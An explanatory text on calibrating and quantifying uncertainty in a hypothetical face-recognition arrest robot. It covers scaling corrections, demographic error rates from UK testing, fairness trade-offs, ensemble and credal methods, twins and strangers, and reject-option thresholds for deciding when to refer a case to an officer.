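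Temperature scaling uses a single number, T. For a yes-or-no identification, it divides the logarithm of the odds by T. A confidence of 97 percent means odds of about 32 to 1. A T of 2 takes the square root of those odds, which gives 5.7 to 1, or 85 percent. A T of 0.5 squares those odds and raises the confidence to 99.9 percent. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest penalty on the known cases. The system's preferred answer stays the same, so its accuracy doesn't change.

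Platt scaling uses two numbers:

corrected probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(az + b))

Here z is the network's raw output. Changing a stretches or compresses the scale, as a temperature does, while changing b multiplies all the odds by the same factor, as a change in the base rate does. If police use a robot at a festival with 100 wanted people in the crowd and then on an ordinary day with ten, a new value of b can correct its stated probabilities, but a new temperature generally can't.

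Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It fits a staircase to the known cases, and the height of each step is the share of cases on it that were correct. The staircase can follow almost any pattern, but each step needs enough cases. If the top step contains 40 identifications that all happened to be right, the robot will report 100 percent.

### What newer vision models do

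By 2025 the leading image classifiers were often underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent networks with three older ones on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories, and found that the recent ones were underconfident. ConvNeXt, a recent network, was right 86.2 percent of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer, an older one, was right 81.8 percent of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling cut these errors to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively. Earlier research had found that accuracy and calibration improved together, but these results show that newer models have not consistently improved at both.

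An underconfident arrest robot would hold back more often than it needed to, which is safer for passers-by than holding back too rarely. But a developer can't assume that a new network will be underconfident. On four sets of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that the ImageNet pattern did not hold and that corrections were less effective on three of them. Corrections also helped less, and sometimes did harm, on pictures very unlike those used to fit them.

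A correction can fail even when the new pictures are only somewhat harder. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) reports fitted temperatures between 0.58 and 0.68, which means the networks were underconfident and the correction raised their confidence. It lowered ECE in eight of nine runs, in one case from 0.062 to 0.031, but the Brier score stayed the same or got slightly worse. The researchers had fitted the temperatures on scans that the networks classified with 98 to 99 percent accuracy, and the correction made the networks too confident on the harder test scans.

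Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can also state a confidence with their answers. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found most of the models it tested overconfident, although OpenAI's o3 was consistently well calibrated. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) found that temperature scaling could not correct the confidences stated by the model MedGemma. MedGemma examined 8,003 images of bowel tissue and never stated a confidence below 90 percent, even when it was wrong. The fit improved steadily as the temperature rose towards 200, the highest value allowed in the search, where every answer had a confidence of about 50 percent. Temperature scaling can lower a high confidence towards 50 percent but not below it, and it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the model states nearly the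 same confidence for both.

These studies tested the recognition of objects and diseases, so they do not show whether a particular face matcher is overconfident or underconfident on a street. But they suggest that a correction needs pictures from the robot's own camera, just as a likelihood ratio does. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) similarly notes that a temperature tuned on one set of pictures often fails on another, and that choosing a suitable temperature requires pictures with known answers from the new setting.

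### The Oxford work on introspective robots

In *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception* (2016), Oxford roboticists Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues asked which kinds of classifier are unsure when they make mistakes, an ability they called introspection. They argued that the two usual measures of a classifier, precision and recall, do not capture it. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the objects sought that the classifier finds. Both count errors after the classifier has chosen an answer, so a mistake made at 51 percent confidence counts the same as one made at 99.99 percent.

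A robot can respond to doubt, so it matters how confident it is when it is wrong. A self-driving car that is only 60 percent sure the road is clear can stop and avoid an accident, but one that is 99.99 percent sure and wrong will drive on. Two classifiers with the same precision and recall can therefore cause very different numbers of accidents.

The team compared seven classifiers of the kinds then common in robotics:

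- Two support vector machines, one linear and one non-linear, each drew the boundary that left the widest gap between two classes.
- LogitBoost combined 500 simple rules, with later rules trained to correct earlier mistakes.
- A random forest took votes from 500 decision trees, each trained on a different part of the data.
- Two Gaussian process classifiers, one linear and one non-linear, averaged over many possible boundaries and gave more weight to the more plausible ones.
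- The informative vector machine was a faster version of the Gaussian process method that used 40 percent of the training examples.

The support vector machines and LogitBoost each use a single boundary. Far from the training examples, many other boundaries would fit the data equally well, and a single boundary can't reflect that. The researchers expected classifiers that average over many boundaries to give less confident predictions in those regions.

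They measured uncertainty with normalised entropy:

H = −(sum over classes of p × log p) ÷ log(number of classes)

Normalized entropy is 0 when the classifier gives one class a probability of 100 percent, and 1 when it gives every class the same probability. With two classes, a confidence of 97 percent gives an entropy of 0.19.

The data came from four public collections of road images, showing German traffic signs, traffic lights in Paris, pedestrians, and cars in a German city. In the first experiment, the team trained each of seven classifiers on 200 pictures of stop signs and 200 of signs prohibiting lorries. On 400 new pictures of the same two signs, all seven had perfect precision and recall. The researchers then showed them five kinds of sign that were not in the training set. The classifiers could choose only between "stop" and "no lorries", so every answer was wrong. The team repeated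 this 40 times with different samples.

| Classifier | Average entropy on the five unfamiliar signs (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|
| Three Gaussian process methods | 0.54–0.93 |
| Random forest | 0.39–0.90 |
| Non-linear support vector machine | 0.41–0.64 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.18–0.71 |
| LogitBoost | 0.01–0.06 |

An entropy of 0.02 corresponds to a confidence of about 99.8 percent, so LogitBoost classified signs absent from its training data with near certainty. A developer could not have detected this from its perfect precision and recall.

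In the second experiment, the classifiers had to pick out traffic lights, pedestrians or cars from background patches. The Gaussian process methods and the support vector machines again had similar precision and recall, but the Gaussian process methods gave less confidence to their wrong answers. They also gave less confidence to their right answers, so a robot using them would ask for help more often. The random forest gave low confidence to nearly all its answers, which made it safe but not very useful.

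The original paper also concluded that introspective classifiers made better decisions. The team simulated a robot choosing whether to stop or go, and raised the penalty for missing an object from one to ten million times the penalty for stopping needlessly. The support vector machines incurred enormous penalties. The researchers later found that this was partly due to a fault in how the machines' scores were converted to probabilities. The conversion never produced a probability between about one in a million and one in 400. It gave some objects that belonged in that range a lower probability, so the simulated robot didn't stop for them.

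Removing the fault improved the non-linear support vector machine, and the differences between the methods were then too small to affect decisions consistently. The random forest was the only real classifier that reliably avoided disastrous errors on all three collections, and it did so by having low confidence in everything. Grimmett and colleagues also simulated two idealised classifiers that were each wrong a quarter of the time. One made mistakes at every level of confidence, while the other made them only when its confidence was low. The second never incurred a higher penalty than the first and often incurred a lower one. The work therefore supports the idea that a robot benefits from having low confidence when it is wrong, but it found no method that made a real classifier do this dependably. The faulty conversion also points to a risk for the arrest robot, since a calibration step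 can itself turn a small doubt into near certainty.

### How many trials a small error rate requires

The more confident a robot is, the harder its figures are to check. Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. They can rule out an error rate of p or more at 95 percent confidence when this chance falls to 5 percent:

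(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n is about 3 ÷ p

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors |
|---|---|
| 4% | 74 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

Showing that a robot's error rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 trials if it makes no errors, and about 470 if it makes one. A robot whose true error rate is only a little below the limit will probably make several errors and need a much longer test.

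The trials have to be alerts, because the officer wants to know how often alerts are wrong. The robot at the station raised about 14 alerts a day, seven of them with scores above 95. Even if every alert scoring above 95 were correct, police would need more than a year to show that fewer than one in 1,000 such alerts was wrong. Someone would also have to confirm who each flagged person was. If the manufacturer changed the software during that year, the earlier trials might no longer apply.

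The trials must also be independent. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test for the British government, recorded no false positives in 3,914 searches at a threshold of 0.9. If the searches were independent, the true false-positive rate would probably be below 0.08 percent. But the searches used pictures of only 401 people, about ten each, and a person who resembles someone in the gallery may do so in every picture. Counting each person as one trial raises the limit to about 0.74 percent, which for 50,000 passers-by means up to 370 false alerts instead of up to 38.

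Police use can provide larger samples. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live face recognition in 2024–25 were true. The ten false alerts make an error rate of about 0.5 percent, though allowing only for chance, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9 percent. This is good evidence about the average alert at those deployments, but it can't show whether a particular alert had a 99.9 percent or a 90 percent chance of being true.

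### Error rates by ethnic group

An average error rate can also hide differences between groups of people. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 identifications the robot makes with 97 percent confidence are of men, and ten of these are wrong, while 200 are of women, and 20 are wrong. The overall error rate is 3 percent, as the robot reported, but the rate is 1.25 percent for men and 10 percent for women, so the reported figure is too high for men and too low for women.

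The National Physical Laboratory found large differences of this kind in the software that British police use to search their national database of custody photographs. It tested version 5.5 of a program by Cognitec, searching for each of 401 volunteers with and without a picture of that person in the gallery. The volunteers came from acting agencies and the police cadets. The gallery held about 180,000 images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of women and men.

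| Volunteers | Searches returning a wrong person, threshold 0.8 | Standard error | Searches finding the right person, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.04 points | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 1.1 points | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 1.5 points | 86.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 2.6 points | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.3 points | 83.0% |

The false-positive rate was about 100 times as high for Asian volunteers as for white ones, and nearly 140 times as high for Black volunteers. These ratios are very uncertain because the standard error for white volunteers was as large as their rate, which suggests that all the false positives in that group came from one person. But the difference between white volunteers and the other two groups was statistically significant, and so was the difference between Black women and Black men. An analysis by ethnicity alone would not have shown how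 much of the problem concerned Black women.

A match is therefore more likely to be wrong for some people than for others. Suppose there is an even chance that the person police are searching for is in the gallery. At the laboratory's rates for a threshold of 0.8, a match would be wrong about 5 percent of the time for a Black person, 4 percent for an Asian person and 0.04 percent for a white person. A program that reported the overall figure of about 3 percent would understate the chance of error for Black and Asian people. To correct this, the arrest robot would need separate score frequencies for each group and a way to determine or guess which group a passer-by belonged to. It would also need enough test pictures, and the laboratory had pictures of only 60 Black women and 51 Black men.

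A false positive in a database search mainly puts at risk the person whose custody photograph the software returns, while one from the arrest robot would put the passer-by at risk. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that trained staff and an investigator review every result, and that police treat results as intelligence, not evidence. It describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances" and says the software finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's figures, detection that high requires a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, and the differences between groups appear in that range.

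Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces pressed to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions of its software were significantly less biased (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant variation between groups.

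### When two kinds of fairness conflict

One standard of fairness requires a stated probability to be equally accurate for every group. Another requires innocent people in every group to face the same risk of a false alert, and wanted people to have the same chance of detection. When wanted people are more common in one group than another, a robot that sometimes makes errors generally can't meet both standards.

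To see why, suppose the station's crowd consists of two groups, each with 25,000 people who are not wanted. Group A also has eight wanted people, and group B has two. In both groups, the robot detects 90 percent of wanted people and falsely flags one in 10,000 of the others.

| | Expected true alerts | Expected false alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 7.2 | 2.5 | 26% |
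| Group B | 1.8 | 2.5 | 58% |

If the robot reports the overall 36 percent chance of error for every alert, it is miscalibrated for both groups. It could instead report 26 percent for group A and 58 percent for group B. But if officers approach people only when the chance of error is below 30 percent, they will approach only people from group A. They will then mistakenly stop innocent people only in group A and miss every wanted person in group B.

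The police could instead require alerts to be equally reliable in both groups. At the same detection rate, the robot would have to cut its false-alert rate in group B to one in 40,000, a quarter of the rate in group A. If the detection and false-alert rates were both equal across the groups, an alert would have the same likelihood ratio in each, so it would be less reliable in group B, where the prior odds are lower.

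A similar conflict arises when the robot gives every passer-by a probability of being wanted. Let π be the base rate in a group, a the average probability given to wanted people, and b the average given to everyone else. If the robot is calibrated, its average probability across the whole group equals the base rate:

π = πa + (1 − π)b, so π ÷ (1 − π) = b ÷ (1 − a)

If a and b are the same in two groups, the base rates must be the same too. The conflict therefore disappears when the groups have equal base rates. It also disappears when identification is perfect, because a is then 1 and b is 0, so the division no longer applies. For alerts alone, the conflict disappears if the robot never raises a false alert.

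A police force could also give up only part of the second standard, letting detection rates differ between groups while keeping alerts equally reliable and false-alert rates equal. In the station example, the robot would still detect 90 percent of wanted people in group B but only 22.5 percent in group A, which few police forces would accept.

This conflict does not explain the National Physical Laboratory's results. The laboratory measured false positives in searches for people who were not in the gallery, so differences in how often each group is wanted could not affect them. Better software could narrow the gap between groups, and so can a higher threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the tested program produced no false positives for any group, but it missed the correct match in 13 percent of searches for Black volunteers and 2 percent of searches for Asian volunteers.

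## Uncertainty about unfamiliar people and situations

A correction fitted to known cases can fail on new ones, and the robot's error probability may not reveal the failure. The arrest robot will sometimes encounter a kind of face, lighting or camera image that was missing from its training. It then needs a way to detect that its usual error probabilities no longer apply.

### Noise and missing knowledge

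Engineers distinguish two sources of doubt. Aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, arises when the observation lacks information, for example because a face is blurred or in shadow. Epistemic uncertainty, or missing knowledge, arises when the system never learned to handle what is in front of it. Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, illustrate the first with a classifier that may be unable to tell apart two kinds of flower that look alike, and the second with a network that may misread a room because it learned only from outdoor scenes.

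More training can fill gaps in a network's knowledge but can't restore detail missing from a blurred picture. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, compare this to tossing a coin. Repeated tosses will show whether it is biased, but not how the next toss will land. A robot can often get a better picture by moving closer or waiting for the person to turn round. That wouldn't help if the camera took infrared pictures at night and the network had learned only from daylight ones, because the tenth infrared picture would be as unfamiliar as the first. The developer would have to train the network on infrared pictures, and until then an officer should make the identification.

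A single percentage may not show which kind of doubt is present. For example, a developer might train five networks separately, each of which estimates the probability that a passer-by is the wanted man.

| Picture | Five estimates | Average | Total uncertainty | Noise | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred, daylight | 60%, 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Sharp, infrared | 99%, 99%, 99%, 2%, 1% | 60% | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.88 |

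The last three columns use entropy, on the scale from 0 to 1 introduced earlier:

entropy of the average = average of the entropies + disagreement

When several models assess the same face, the average entropy of their predictions measures noise, and their disagreement measures missing knowledge. The robot would report a 40 percent chance of error for both a blurred face and one seen in infrared, but it should move closer to the blurred face and refer the infrared one to an officer.

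Real systems separate noise from missing knowledge less cleanly. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found the two measures highly correlated in tests on two classification datasets. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes experiments in which measures of noise were about as good at spotting unfamiliar inputs as measures of missing knowledge. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) advises thorough testing in the specific setting before using the split in high-stakes decisions. An arrest robot could use the split to choose what to try first, but it should hold back if either measure is high.

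### Ensembles, Bayesian networks and novelty detectors

To build an ensemble, a developer trains the same network design several times with different random starting weights and a different order of training pictures. The networks give similar answers for faces like those in the training set, but their answers may differ for other faces. On the street, the robot runs every network on each face, takes the average of their outputs as its answer, and uses the spread as a measure of missing knowledge.

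Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026) write in *UfM* that an ensemble of N networks needs N training runs, N sets of weights in memory and N calculations per picture. That is a lot of computation and memory for a battery-powered robot. Their method runs one network per picture and compares the network's estimates of the same place as the camera moves. They tested it on estimating distances in unfamiliar indoor scenes. Combined with a noise estimate, it used 3 percent of an ensemble's energy and had a calibration error 24 to 28 percent lower. On a miniature robot, it processed 30 pictures a second at 63 millijoules each, or about 2 watts. But the method assumes that nothing in the scene moves, so it would need changes to work on pedestrians.

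Agreement between networks can also be misleading. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, notes that an ensemble reports little uncertainty when its members share a mistake. An ensemble also never directly compares a new input with the training data. If all five networks learned from a collection with few bearded men, they might all confuse the same two bearded men.

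A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The developer starts with a broad distribution, called a prior, which training narrows wherever the data are informative. For each new face, the robot draws many sets of weights, runs the network with each set and measures how much the answers vary. Rabiee and Biswas describe such networks as slow to train and hard to scale up. Gaussian processes, which did well in the Oxford experiments, are also hard to scale up, because the computation they need grows with the cube of the number of training examples. A common shortcut, Monte Carlo dropout, trains one network and runs each picture through it several times with different units switched off at random. This avoids repeated training, but 20 passes still take about 20 times as much computation as one.

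A novelty detector checks whether the picture itself is unusual. One kind, the autoencoder, compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. After training on ordinary street pictures, it rebuilds similar ones well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large rebuilding error suggests that the picture is unfamiliar. This needs only one extra network. But Rabiee and Biswas point out that such detectors don't measure noise, so a blurred face may raise no alarm if that kind of blur was familiar from training. An odd hat might raise one even when the face match is correct.

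Developers can also add a check for unfamiliar inputs to a network that has already been trained. *ATOM-CBF* (2025), a paper on safe robot control, describes one such method, SCOD, which tests whether the network's output for a new input depends on parameters that the training data left uncertain. The paper cites earlier work in which SCOD often matched or beat ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs, with less computation at run time.

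### Reporting a range of probabilities

Averaging the networks' answers discards the disagreement between them, so credal methods keep the answers separate and report a range. In the version by Caprio and colleagues, the developer chooses several priors and, optionally, several network designs. The developer then trains one Bayesian network for each combination, so three priors and two designs would make six networks.

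Suppose the six networks give probabilities of 97, 96, 94, 88, 75 and 61 percent that a passer-by is the wanted man. Their average would give a 15 percent chance of error. The credal report would give a range of 3 to 39 percent, and a cautious robot would act on the 39 percent. The system can also list the smallest set of answers that every network gives a probability of at least, say, 90 percent.

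The University of Manchester's *Building safer AI for cars and medical devices* (2025) presents the method as a way to separate doubts that more data could reduce from doubts that will always remain. The published tests support this only in part. Caprio and colleagues trained networks on one of four picture collections (everyday objects, clothing, handwritten digits and house numbers) and then showed them the other three. Unfamiliar pictures should mainly raise the measure of missing knowledge. But when networks trained on everyday objects were shown handwritten digits, that measure rose 1.8-fold, while the noise measure rose 4.6-fold. When networks trained on handwritten digits were shown clothing, the measure of missing knowledge fell.

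The way the researchers measured missing knowledge may be partly responsible. They used the gap between the highest and lowest entropy of any single network, which is a lower limit on the quantity they wanted to measure. Networks that assign high probability to different answers all have low entropy, so the gap is small. It would be only 0.06 for the infrared face in the table above, even though the networks disagree completely.

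The ranges themselves did better in a simulation of a race car on unfamiliar racing lines. They were meant to contain the car's next position 99 percent of the time. The credal ranges contained it 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 98.0 percent for an averaged ensemble. However, the credal method takes a lot of computing. The picture tests used four networks with 20 draws each, or 80 runs per picture. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) lists credal methods that need less computing, some of which use ordinary ensembles. But *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that converting an ensemble's answers into a range still captures only the disagreement that random starting weights produce.

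### A second model that predicts failure

Another approach is to train a second model to predict when the first will fail. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) did this at Carnegie Mellon University with a drone that flew through dense forest. The drone's vision system estimated distances from a single forward camera, and its planner chose among 78 five-metre paths, so a bad distance estimate could send it into a tree.

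The second model needed many examples of failure. To get them without labelling pictures by hand, the team mounted a stereo camera beside the single camera and treated the stereo distance measurements as correct. They scored each picture by the share of paths that the vision system had correctly judged clear or blocked. They collected 60,000 pictures in summer and winter and used 50,000 for training and 10,000 for validation.

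In flight, the second model used the camera picture and the motion between frames to produce a failure score from 0 to 1. It did not use the vision system's output. If the score passed 0.5, the drone abandoned its plan and moved sideways, up or down for three seconds without turning, to get better pictures.

The drone flew at 1.5 metres a second on a safety tether and covered more than 1,000 metres on average without crashing. It performed significantly better than it did with an earlier control method, especially among dense trees. The model raised alarms for overexposed pictures, fast rotations and open ground, which it had not been trained on. But the team had no correct distances to compare against during these flights, so they could not tell how many of the alarms were justified.

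On recorded pictures, where the results could be checked, the second model was better than the vision system's own confidence at choosing which pictures to reject. The confidence of one particularly inaccurate vision system did little better than chance.

An arrest robot could use a similar model to learn that glare or motion blur tends to precede false matches. Collecting the training data would be harder, because no second camera can supply a passer-by's true identity. The model would also miss lookalikes, since a clear picture of a lookalike contains nothing unusual.

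Rabiee and Biswas built models that predict how large an error will be, whereas earlier models predicted only success or failure. Their robot keeps learning after deployment by checking its sensors against one another, without human labels. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) used predicted vision errors to estimate where a robot's navigation would fail, because serious failures are too rare to learn from directly. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023), Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir had a simulated delivery robot reassess its chances of success during a task whenever its observations diverged from its predictions.

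Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, turned their design assumptions into automatic checks. Their simulated robot had to find its charger in a maze while checking assumptions such as whether the camera picture was up to date and whether the wheels moved at the expected speed. The more violations of these assumptions it detected, the longer it took to reach the charger, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. After learning from two mazes, it could distinguish likely successes from likely failures in two new ones, even early in a run. The checks and predictions took more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with 1,100 for the robot's behaviour. An arrest robot could similarly check whether its lens is clean and how old the wanted person's photograph is.

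### A twin, a mask and a stranger

A face recognition system used to find a wanted man can mistake his identical twin for him. *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (Zang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2022 NIST test that used thresholds at which one in 10,000 comparisons between people who are not twins produces a false match. Most algorithms accepted one twin as the other 98 to 99 percent of the time, and the best did so 47.5 percent of the time. If both brothers are equally likely to walk past, an alert from a typical algorithm will be wrong about half the time.

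None of the methods above would reliably warn of this, because the picture may be sharp, the face is of a familiar kind, and all the networks in an ensemble may agree. The robot doesn't know that a twin exists, which it could learn from a family record, and it can't use small details. Zang and colleagues tested current matchers on 80 pairs of celebrity twins and found them just over 76 percent accurate, where guessing would give 50 percent. In 43 of the pairs, a mole, freckle or other skin mark distinguished the twins, but the matchers did not use these marks. In an earlier study, people with unlimited time to compare high-quality pictures were right 93 percent of the time on average, and often relied on such marks. But in *Twin identification over viewpoint change* (2022), a neural network outperformed the human participants.

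A masked face can involve both kinds of doubt. There is noise because the mask hides information, and there is missing knowledge if the training pictures contained no masks. Erlygin (2024) notes in *Holistic Uncertainty Estimation For Open-Set Recognition* that a face's vector can shift unpredictably when features are missing, so it may land near the wrong person's. Some newer networks produce a spread of possible vectors for each face, and a wide spread indicates that the picture is poor. Training on masked faces would help a network set that spread correctly, but the mask would still hide part of the face, so the robot would have to find other evidence or let the person go.

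The third person is not on any watchlist or in any database. A classifier that can only choose among the 500 people on the watchlist must divide 100 percent among them, so it will always name somebody. The Oxford classifiers had the same problem when they had to label unfamiliar road signs as "stop" or "no lorries". A novelty detector may not help, because a stranger can have an ordinary face. The system needs another possible answer, "none of these", with its own probability.

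Erlygin's method gives it one. It assumes that the vectors of unknown people are spread evenly over all possible directions. For a picture of good quality, the calculation simplifies to

P(none of these) = β ÷ (β + (1 − β) × r)

Here β is the probability, before the system looks at the face, that the person is not on the list. To find r, the system calculates for each listed person the ratio of how probable the face is if it belongs to them to how probable it is if it belongs to an unknown person, then averages these ratios. If the ratio is 1,000 for one man and practically zero for the other 499 people, r is 2.

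| Answers the system allows | Probability that this is the man on the list |
|---|---|
| Only the 500 people on the list | Nearly 100% |
| The list and "none of these", with β = 50% | 67% |
| The list and "none of these", with ten wanted people among 50,010 passers-by | 0.04% |

Erlygin's experiments used a β of 50 percent, which would be far too low for the station. Real faces probably also cluster more than the method assumes, so close lookalikes would be more common than it predicts.

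The answer "none of these" can also be wrong. A blurred picture of a wanted person may resemble nobody on the list, and a simple system would then report near certainty that the person is a stranger. Erlygin's full method takes picture quality into account and reports high uncertainty for such a picture, as well as for a good picture that resembles two people on the list. The robot can then try to get a better picture before it decides.

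### When the robot's own model is wrong

A more general objection to error probabilities is that the robot calculates them with a model of how faces, cameras and crowds behave, so each figure is the chance of error only if that model is right. The calculation leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. For example, if a clerk attached the wrong photograph to a warrant, the robot could match that photograph perfectly and still have the wrong person. Rabiee and Biswas make a similar point about standard formulas for errors in robot vision. These formulas assume that the robot has correctly matched its measurements to objects, so they give only a weak lower limit on the uncertainty.

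The omission matters most when the reported figure is small. In full,

P(wrong) = P(model right) × P(wrong if model right) + P(model wrong) × P(wrong if model wrong)

Suppose a robot reports a 0.1 percent chance of error, but there is a 2 percent chance that its model has failed, in which case half its identifications are wrong. The actual chance of error is 0.98 × 0.1 percent + 0.02 × 50 percent, or about 1.1 percent, which is 11 times what the robot reported. The robot could include the 2 percent in its calculation, but estimating that number would also require a model.

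Novelty alarms answer part of the objection because they can detect some failures as they happen, but they cover only the kinds of change their designers chose to monitor. Gautam and colleagues did not check whether their robot's camera was in the expected position, because such a check was too difficult to build. An alarm on camera pictures would also miss the clerk's mistake, because the pictures would look normal.

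Outside testers who compare the robot's identifications with people's true identities count every error, including those whose cause nobody foresaw. The error rate they measure can be accurate even if the robot's model is wrong, but it applies only to future cases that resemble the tested ones. Ordinary tests suggested that the algorithms in the NIST study would make one false match in 10,000 comparisons, and their failure on twins was found only when someone tested twins.

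Wider ranges help when the developer doesn't know which of several models is right. Caprio and colleagues prove that even if the truth lies outside the set of models, the set is at least as close to it as any single model in the set. They also argue that the range widens when the starting assumptions conflict with the data. But the range may still not contain the true probability. A range from 0 to 100 percent would always contain it, but would give an officer no useful information.

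The objection therefore still applies to failures that nobody has monitored, tested or included in the range. Error probabilities are still useful, but the objection limits how small a figure the robot can justify. For example, an outside test of 300 independent alerts with no errors would support a figure of 1 percent but not 0.1 percent, whatever the robot's own calculation gives.

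## When the robot should act, ask or let the person go

The right choice depends on both how likely the robot is to be wrong and how bad each kind of mistake would be. A 4 percent chance of error may be low enough to send an officer a photograph but too high to seize a stranger.

### The threshold for detaining someone

Suppose the robot can only detain the person or let them go. Let p be the probability that the identification is correct, so the error probability is 1 − p. Detaining is a mistake if the person is someone else, and letting go is a mistake if the person is wanted:

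expected cost of detaining = (1 − p) × C_wrong

expected cost of letting go = p × C_missed

Detaining has the lower expected cost when

p > C_wrong ÷ (C_wrong + C_missed)

If a wrongful arrest counts ten times as much as a missed one, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.91. The robot would then detain the person if it reported a 4 percent chance of error, because p would be 0.96. For the average alert at the station, where p was 0.64, it would let the person go.

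Only the ratio between the two costs affects the threshold.

| A wrongful arrest counts as much as | Threshold for detaining |
|---|---|
| 1 missed arrest | 50% |
| 10 missed arrests | 90.9% |
| 100 missed arrests | 99.0% |
| 1,000 missed arrests | 99.9% |

Confirming that a robot meets the last threshold would take about 3,000 independent alerts without an error, by the earlier arithmetic on trials.

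In *Embracing Uncertainty*, Chris Bishop of Microsoft Research recommends estimating the probability first and making the decision in a separate step. His example is cancer screening. A scan with a 30 percent chance of showing cancer is probably normal, but nobody would want that patient cleared, so the screening programme might clear only scans with a chance below 1 percent. If one kind of mistake becomes more or less serious, the developer can adjust the decision step without retraining the network. Police could likewise use one face matcher with different thresholds for a man who skipped a court date and a man wanted for murder.

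### Adding the option to ask

The robot can also abstain by asking an officer to check. Suppose for now that the officer is always right, and that asking costs r, which covers the officer's time and the delay to the person. The robot should then

- detain if p > 1 − r ÷ C_wrong
- let the person go if p < r ÷ C_missed
- ask if p is in between.

If a wrongful arrest carries a penalty of 10, a missed arrest 1 and asking 0.2, the robot minimizes its expected penalty by detaining the person when the probability that the arrest is correct is above 0.98, letting them go when it is below 0.20, and asking otherwise.

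| Case | p | Cost of detaining | Cost of letting go | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot reports a 4% chance of error | 0.96 | 0.4 | 0.96 | **0.2** |
| Average station alert, ten wanted people in the crowd | 0.64 | 3.6 | 0.64 | **0.2** |
| Average station alert, one wanted person in the crowd | 0.15 | 8.5 | **0.15** | 0.2 |

The robot with the 4 percent chance of error would have detained the person under the two-way rule. Now it should ask.

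Engineers call this third choice the reject option, and the rule for using it Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published on it in 1957 and 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of a threshold the probability falls. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for rejection, the system acts at any probability above 0.8, so it does the same thing at 0.88 as at 0.96. The option is useful only if its penalty is low enough. In the arrest example, the middle range disappears once the penalty for asking exceeds 0.91.

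The upper threshold does not depend on the harm done by missing the wanted person. Suppose he is so dangerous that the harm of missing him is set at 100. If the robot cannot ask, its threshold for detaining someone falls to 9 percent, and 10 of every 11 people detained at that threshold would be the wrong ones. If it can ask, the upper threshold stays at 98 percent and the lower one falls from 20 percent to 0.2 percent. A robot that can ask should therefore respond to the danger by checking many more people, without detaining anyone on weaker evidence.

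All of this assumes p is accurate. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off. If the robot reports 98.5 percent when the true figure is 93 percent, it will detain the person with an expected loss of 0.7, when asking would have had a loss of 0.2.

### How often the robot decides, and how often it is wrong

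A system's coverage is the share of cases it decides for itself, and its selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Raising the confidence threshold for deciding usually lowers both. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 alerts, a calibrated robot is 99 percent confident in 300, 95 percent in another 300, 80 percent in 200 and 50 percent in the remaining 200. It detains people when its confidence is above a chosen level and asks about the rest.

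| Robot detains at | Coverage | Wrongful arrests | Selective risk | Total cost if asking costs 0.2 | Total cost if asking costs 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 30% | 3 | 1% | **170** | 590 |
| 95% or more | 60% | 18 | 3% | 260 | **500** |
| 80% or more | 80% | 58 | 7% | 620 | 740 |
| Any confidence | 100% | 158 | 16% | 1,580 | 1,580 |

A manufacturer that advertises a 1 percent error rate should also state the coverage, which is the share of alerts the robot decides itself. A robot could avoid all errors by leaving every alert to officers, and it could reach 1 percent by leaving them 700 of every 1,000 to check.

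### Choosing whom to ask

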